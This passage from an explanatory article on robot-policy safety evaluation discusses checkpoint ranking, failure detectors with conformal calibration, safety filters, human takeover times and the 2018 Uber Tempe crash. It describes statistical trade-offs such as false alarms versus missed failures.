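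At a minute per run, the saving is only 20–40 minutes per task, and it could be smaller in practice. Liao and colleagues simulated the selection using runs they had already recorded, so switching between combinations took no time. A person testing a real robot could finish every object position at one table height before changing the height, but the method may require a new height and camera position after each run. It also varies only the three factors the researchers chose, so it won't reveal that a policy fails in bright sunlight if lighting isn't one of them.

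### Ranking policies without running them

Training usually produces a series of *checkpoints*, versions of the policy saved at regular intervals, and the last one isn't always the best. Testing ten checkpoints 30 times each takes 300 runs per task. An alternative that needs no new runs is to compare each checkpoint's actions with the expert's in demonstrations left out of training. But the average error can be low even if the policy makes one large mistake that would ruin the task.

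Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, score the same comparison differently. For each moment of a demonstration, they measure how much the recorded actions vary in similar situations. A checkpoint whose action stays within that range gets a score $p_t$ of 1 for the moment, and one whose action lies further off gets less. The score for a demonstration of $T$ steps is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_1p_2\cdots p_t.$$

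Each step's score is multiplied by the scores of all earlier steps, so a mistake also lowers the score at every later step. If one of four steps scores 0.5 and the rest score 1, the average is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.75 when the mistake is at the third step, but 0.5 when it is at the first. Early mistakes count for more because a robot that goes wrong early may never reach the later situations in the demonstration.

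In one test, Kim and colleagues disturbed a simulated policy in two ways that changed its average error by almost the same amount. Small disturbances throughout the task lowered the policy's success rate by 4 percentage points and its RACE score by 1.4%. Larger disturbances at the critical moment, when the robot aligned a lid with a box, lowered the success rate by 40 percentage points and the RACE score by 53%.

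Over eight simulated tasks with 12 checkpoints each, RACE ranked the best checkpoint in its top three 75% of the time and in its top five 95% of the time. The ordinary training loss did so 59% and 75% of the time. Testing only RACE's top five therefore needs 58% fewer runs and seldom misses the best checkpoint. Kim and colleagues also compared the scores with 1,800 runs on a real robot. For one type of policy, the ordinary loss tended to rank the checkpoints in the wrong order, whereas RACE's ranking agreed with the success rates.

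RACE still requires work from the expert. For each real task, Kim and colleagues used 30 demonstrations to score the checkpoints, more than the 20 they had recorded for training. They also adjusted the scoring for each task. In simulation, using the same settings for all tasks lowered the score's average rank correlation with success from 0.80 to 0.69. The score is not a success rate, so the top-ranked checkpoint may still be a bad policy. Kim and colleagues say that a team must test the chosen checkpoints before using them.

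### Robots that test themselves

Automating the resetting and judging can also save human time. Badithela and colleagues describe AutoEval, which uses trained robot models to reset the scene and decide whether each run succeeded. The coding agents in NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* do similar work during training. With such a system, a robot could complete 3,000 two-minute trials in just over four days of continuous running, plus the time for resets, and would need a person mainly when something breaks.

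However, people have to check that the automatic judge is reliable. If it wrongly reports a failure in 1% of good runs, 3,000 trials will produce about 30 false alarms, which a person can review on video in perhaps half an hour. Missed failures are a bigger problem, because nobody has a reason to look at those runs. If the judge misses half of all failures, people can conclude from 3,000 apparently flawless trials only that the policy fails less than once in 500 trials, rather than less than once in 1,000. To measure how many failures the judge misses, people need recordings of real ones. Even a judge that recognises all of 20 recorded failures could miss up to 14% of failures overall, by the same calculation as for 20 flawless trials.

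A learned *world model* can replace the physical test. Starting from a picture or a written description, this network generates video of what would happen if the robot took a given action. Badithela and colleagues note that setting up a scene this way is much faster than building a physics simulator, but the video can show events that could not happen, such as a cup staying in the gripper when it would really have slipped out. The paired real runs that correct a simulator could also correct a world model, as long as the model's results correlate with real ones.

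### Why certifying a policy is still expensive

These methods have made it cheaper to find out which policy is better or where a policy is weak, but they help much less when a developer has to show that dangerous failures are rare.

A sequential test can reject a bad policy early, but it doesn't reduce the number of trials needed to approve a good one. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 trials, each successful trial multiplies the evidence that the policy meets the limit by at most 1/0.999. Reaching the factor of 20 needed for 95% confidence therefore takes at least 2,995 trials without a failure, the same number that the simple formula requires.

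Paired simulation is hard to check when failures are rare. If a policy fails once in 1,000 trials, a set of 60 real runs has a 94% chance of containing no failure. The correction to the simulator's results then comes entirely from successful runs, so a developer cannot tell whether the simulator predicts failures accurately.

Staging dangerous situations can save far more trials. Suppose a delivery robot must fail on fewer than one trip in a million, which would take about three million flawless trips to show. Suppose also that it can fail only when a child runs in front of it, and that a child does so on one trip in 1,000. The developer then only has to show that the robot fails in fewer than one in 1,000 of these encounters, which takes 2,995 flawless staged trials with a dummy.

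This reduces the number of trials a thousandfold, but it depends on two assumptions that the staged trials cannot test. The developer must know how often children run in front of the robot, and the robot must never fail on any other kind of trip. If it also fails once in 100,000 trips because of a reflection in a shop window, it is at least ten times as dangerous as the limit allows, yet it could still pass all 2,995 trials with the dummy.

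## Does a policy stay safe when the expert does less?

Papers that claim both safety and less work for the expert use "safe" in different senses. It can mean that nothing goes badly wrong during training, that the finished policy is safe on its own, or that the policy is safe to use because it can call a person. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the other two.

To show that training is safe, researchers have to count harmful events while the learner is in control, with an expert who reacts as slowly as a person. Lemmel and colleagues state that their tube of familiar situations kept a simulated agent safe throughout training on a simple navigation task, but the expert was a trained network that could take over instantly. The tube marks where the expert usually goes, and checking it against known dangers is optional. For the walking and balancing tasks, Lemmel's team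 computed the tube at a confidence level of only 80%.

To show that the finished policy is safe, a developer has to run it many times without expert help. A training record can't replace these trials, as the frequent crashes of PVP's finished policy showed.

The claim that a policy is safe because it can call a person requires evidence that the alarm comes early enough, that the person responds correctly and that a rescue is still possible by then. *SAFARI* (Di Palo and Johns, 2020), an early system, avoided part of this problem by having a robot arm ask for demonstrations when its uncertainty passed a threshold during training, but halt when that happened in use. Halting is usually safe for an arm at a table, but not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

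### Most calls are false alarms

Suppose a robot runs 10,000 episodes and needs help in 200 of them (2%), and the gate that decides when to call the expert is right 96% of the time, both in episodes that need help and in those that don't. The gate catches 192 of the episodes that need help and misses 8. It also calls the expert in 4% of the other 9,800 episodes, or 392, so about two-thirds of its 584 calls are false alarms.

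A gate this good is plausible, at least in simulation. Reward-DAgger reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96 on all four simulated tasks in Li and colleagues' detection test. But balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on dangerous episodes and the accuracy on safe ones, so 0.96 could also describe a gate that misses 16 of the 200 dangerous episodes and never calls the expert needlessly, or one that misses none and makes 784 needless calls.

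A developer can lower the threshold to catch more failures, but the gate will then make more unnecessary calls to the expert. The table is based on the assumption that the gate's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for dangerous episodes and one for the rest.

| Dangerous episodes caught | Missed, out of 200 | Needless calls, out of 9,800 | Share of calls that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
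| 90% | 20 | 130 | 42% |
| 96% | 8 | 392 | 67% |
| 99% | 2 | 1,180 | 86% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 3,340 | 94% |

If $p$ is the share of episodes that need help, $t$ the share of those that the gate catches, and $f$ the share of the other episodes in which it calls anyway, then

$$\text{share of calls that are real}=\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}.$$

When danger is rarer, the share of episodes that need help ($p$) shrinks, but the rate of needless calls in ordinary episodes ($f$) does not. If only one episode in 1,000 needs help, the gate with 96% accuracy still makes about 400 needless calls in 10,000 episodes, and only about one call in 43 is needed. For half the calls to be needed, the gate could call needlessly in only about one ordinary episode in 1,000. Testing the gate is also harder, because a developer would have to run about 200,000 episodes to collect 200 that need help.

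Even when the gate is right to call the expert, it can do so too late. Reward-DAgger reacts only after a failure has begun, which limits its use in high-risk settings. A robot may repeat a failed grasp for several seconds before the gate calls the expert.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

*Conformal calibration* sets the alarm threshold using successful runs, so nobody has to cause failures to collect examples. It works with any score that tends to rise when a run looks unusual:

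1. Collect $N$ successful runs of the policy.
2. Note the highest score in each run and sort these peaks from lowest to highest.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and set the threshold at the peak in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, rounding up.

With 19 calibration runs and $\alpha=0.05$, the alarm threshold is the highest of the 19 peaks, so a new successful run sets off the alarm only if its peak is higher still. If the 20 runs are *exchangeable*, or statistically alike, each is equally likely to have the highest peak, so the chance of a false alarm is at most one in 20. In practice, the new run must come from the same policy in the same kind of conditions as the calibration runs.

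*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of runs a developer might have collected. With a single set of 19 runs, there is about a 14% chance ($0.9^{19}$) that the true rate is above 10%.

The guarantee also covers only false alarms. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, this kind of calibration "does not guarantee the detection of failures"; such a guarantee would require examples of failures or assumptions about them. Researchers therefore have to measure how many failures a detector catches.

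In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), Huang, Cai and colleagues tested a failure detector on four tasks modelled on surgery, two in simulation and two on a real surgical robot with artificial tissue. The detector learns from demonstrations how the camera image normally changes after each movement, and its score rises when the image changes in some other way. They calibrated it with 19 successful runs per task. With a camera on the robot's wrist, it caught 95.6% of 320 failures and raised a false alarm in 2 of 80 successful runs. With a fixed camera, it caught only 46.2% of the failures but raised no false alarms.

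Huang and colleagues caused 230 of the failures on purpose, for instance by making the gripper open. The wrist camera caught 98.7% of these but only 87.8% of the 90 that the policy produced by itself. Staged failures may therefore make a detector look better than it will be in use. Detection took an average of 0.98 seconds from the start of a failure, and 3.4 seconds when an object had started in an unusual place.

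The trade-off between missed failures and needless calls remains after calibration. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses both unfamiliar camera images and high uncertainty about the next movements as signals. It tests several alarm rules on three simulated and two real tasks. The last two columns of the table apply the paper's detection rates to the 10,000 episodes above.

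| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successful runs left alone | Missed, out of 200 | Needless calls, out of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, conformal threshold | 72% | 84% | 56 | 1,568 |
| Both signals, simpler threshold with no guarantee | 91% | 65% | 18 | 3,430 |
| Either signal, conformal threshold | 98% | 18% | 4 | 8,036 |

Römer and colleagues set an acceptable false-alarm rate of between 1% and 10%, but the actual rate in the first row of the table was 16%. One likely reason is that many test runs used altered scenes, such as ones with blocks of a different size, which the guarantee does not cover. Ordinary use might produce fewer needless calls than the table shows.

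*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE, an earlier detector that predicts failure from a policy's internal signals, on a real robot with new objects, clutter and different lighting. With one policy, SAFE's F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct, was 0.41 averaged over a range of thresholds. Always predicting failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed. Adding runs with altered scenes and reworded instructions to the detector's training and calibration raised its score to 0.54. With a second policy, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for always predicting failure. Rajaprakash and colleagues note that adding these runs does not restore the formal guarantee, and that the detector may still fail in conditions the runs do not cover.

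### When the learner keeps changing

In interactive imitation learning, the policy changes after every round of corrections, but *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states that a threshold is valid only for the policy that produced the calibration runs. Li and colleagues left three detectors out of their real-robot comparison because each needed new runs after every update, and calibration with 20 runs was highly unstable.

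A new policy can also change how other people behave. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car and a pedestrian. Recordings of people crossing in front of a slow car do not show how people will react when the car accelerates. If the developer updates the car to drive faster, the old recordings no longer support the safety guarantee.

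Their remedy is to add a safety margin in proportion to how much the policy has changed. The developer might start by assuming that pedestrians stay within two metres of their predicted paths. After each round, the developer measures how far pedestrians strayed, adds the margin for the next update and plans with the new distance. To calculate the margin, the developer must know a limit on how strongly pedestrians react to the car, which is hard to establish on a real street.

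The method also needs many runs. Its threshold uses a stricter error rate than the one the developer wants,

$$\bar\alpha=\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the calibration runs are misleading. This rate has to be above zero. If $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 5%, that takes at least 600 runs after every update, or 20 hours at two minutes each. A team that retrains after every few corrections would spend far more time calibrating than correcting.

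Other corrections reweight the old runs to resemble the new conditions, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the weights are hard to compute for high-dimensional data, such as camera images.

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that recalibrates its uncertainty during the run. The robot puts a range around each action it plans. It widens the range when the expert's action falls outside it and narrows the range slightly when the action falls inside. The robot asks for help when the range is wide. When the expert changed from wiping in a straight line to wiping in zigzags, the robot asked more often and learned the new movement faster than with EnsembleDAgger.

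In the long run, the range is guaranteed to contain the expert's action about as often as the developer specified, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real robot runs are finite. The guarantee also allows errors to cluster, so a car could meet a 95% target even if most of its errors occurred at junctions.

### Filters that override the policy

A *safety filter* checks each action just before the machine carries it out and changes it if it looks unsafe. It needs no expert during the run, but someone must define what the machine must avoid.

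Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a number $h$ that is positive in safe situations and zero at the boundary of danger. It could be the distance between a robot's hand and a glass, minus a margin. The filter picks the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge -c\,h.$$

The hand may approach the boundary, but the limit on its approach speed falls as it gets closer. If $c$ is 10 per second, the limit is 1 metre per second at 10 cm from the boundary and 10 cm per second at 1 cm. In theory, a hand that starts on the safe side never crosses it.

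In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) used a safety filter to keep a robot arm away from an object unrelated to its task. The filter covered the gripper, wrist and forearm and tracked the object by camera. Across six simulated conditions, five with a moving object, the share of episodes with a collision fell from 65.6% to 27.3%, and the share in which the robot completed the task without a collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. A real arm touched the object in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

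Collisions can still happen because the mathematical guarantee assumes a stationary object, exact knowledge of its position and shape, and continuous control. Agarwal's filter updated the object's position about four times a second, so a hand moving at 1 metre per second could travel 25 cm between updates. When no action satisfied the condition, the system carried out the policy's original action. Agarwal therefore presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result without a guarantee. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that filters working from images did worse than filters given the true positions of objects.

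A filter can also make the policy fail at its task. If it pushes the arm aside to avoid an obstacle, the arm may end up in a position that no demonstration covers, which is the old problem of compounding error. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) added a moving obstacle to three simulated tasks. Average success was 91% with no filter and 4% with a control barrier function. Their own filter, PACS, keeps the arm on its planned path and only slows or stops it. Average success with PACS was 69% when the rules forbade any contact and 72% when they allowed gentle contact.

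PACS lets the arm move only if it can still stop safely afterwards, wherever the obstacle could be by then. This is a stronger guarantee than a lower collision rate. It holds as long as the obstacle's speed and acceleration, and the errors in measuring its position, stay within the assumed limits. It covers only collisions and the force of contact, so a robot could still spill boiling water without violating it.

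A blocked robot may also need more help from people. In one set of tasks in *VLPSA* (2026), a filter covering the robot's whole body nearly doubled the share of runs that were both safe and successful but lowered the overall success rate. Some robots kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked them from touching, and in a workplace someone would have to intervene.

### Can the person take over in time?

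Safety depends on both the gate and the person who answers its calls. In the example of 10,000 episodes, suppose the person resolves 90% of the real calls. Of the 192 dangerous episodes that the gate catches, about 19 still end badly, as do the 8 it misses, for a total of 27. A more sensitive gate that catches 99% of dangerous episodes misses only 2, but it also makes three times as many needless calls. If these interruptions lower the person's success rate to 85%, about 32 episodes end badly, so the more sensitive gate makes the system less safe. These success rates are illustrative, but they show why researchers have to test the gate and the person together.

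Taking hold of the controls is the quickest part of a takeover. Eriksson and Stanton found in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) that drivers in a simulator took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control when asked to do so in a non-emergency. A car at 50 km/h travels 26 to 357 metres in that time. Drivers would presumably hurry more in an emergency. Merat and colleagues found in *Transition to Manual* (2014) that steering took about 35–40 seconds to become stable after drivers took over, so a driver with both hands on the wheel may not yet be fully in control.

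Sometimes drivers must intervene without a takeover request. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, had 24 drivers supervise a simulated car that overtook other traffic at 50 km/h. On every automated trip, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. The drivers reacted about 1.3 standard deviations faster when they and the automation steered together throughout than when the automation steered until they intervened, although the researchers detected the start of a reaction slightly differently in the two modes.

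These drivers had good reason to stay alert, because the researchers had warned them about failures and every trip included one, though each trip lasted less than two minutes. A supervisor who sees one failure a month has much less reason to stay alert. George and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers who only monitored a car became less vigilant, and those who relied too much on the automation reacted more slowly.

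People may also misjudge how well they are supervising. In a study by George and colleagues, drivers who reacted slowly tended to report feeling more in control, the opposite of what the researchers expected. This evidence is preliminary because the study had only 24 participants, all young and from one university, but it is a reason not to rely on supervisors' own confidence.

### The Tempe crash

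In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A paid operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the operator had looked up from a phone only about a second before the impact. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

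The car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. When it recognised the emergency, with 1.2 seconds left, it held back its braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The company had in effect reduced false alarms by relying on the operator to deal with real emergencies.

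The Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for assessing the risks and supervising its operators poorly. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, removing the colleague who might have noticed the phone. Uber could check recordings of its operators but rarely did.

### Monitoring, rotation and remote help

This could be blamed on bad management, since a company can watch its supervisors, rotate them or move them out of the vehicle. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators per car and began monitoring their attention in real time. A camera can detect that someone is looking at a phone, but it's much harder to tell whether a person who is looking at the road is thinking about it. In 2024, the IIHS rated the safeguards in 14 partly automated driving systems in ordinary cars, including how well they kept drivers attentive,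 and judged 11 poor.

Rotating supervisors shortens each stretch of watching, but if people watch for only half of each shift, every watched hour costs twice as much in wages unless they do other useful work in between. Just after each change, the new supervisor also does not yet know the situation.

Remote help saves the most labour because one person can serve many machines. It works if the machine can keep itself safe until the person answers. For example, Waymo's remote staff advise a car on how to proceed when a situation is unclear, but the car still controls its own steering and braking, so the staff do not have to prevent a crash at a second's notice. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes is strong evidence that this arrangement can be safe, although it does not show how much the remote staff contribute. A robot that would drop a patient while waiting for an answer still needs somebody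 beside it.
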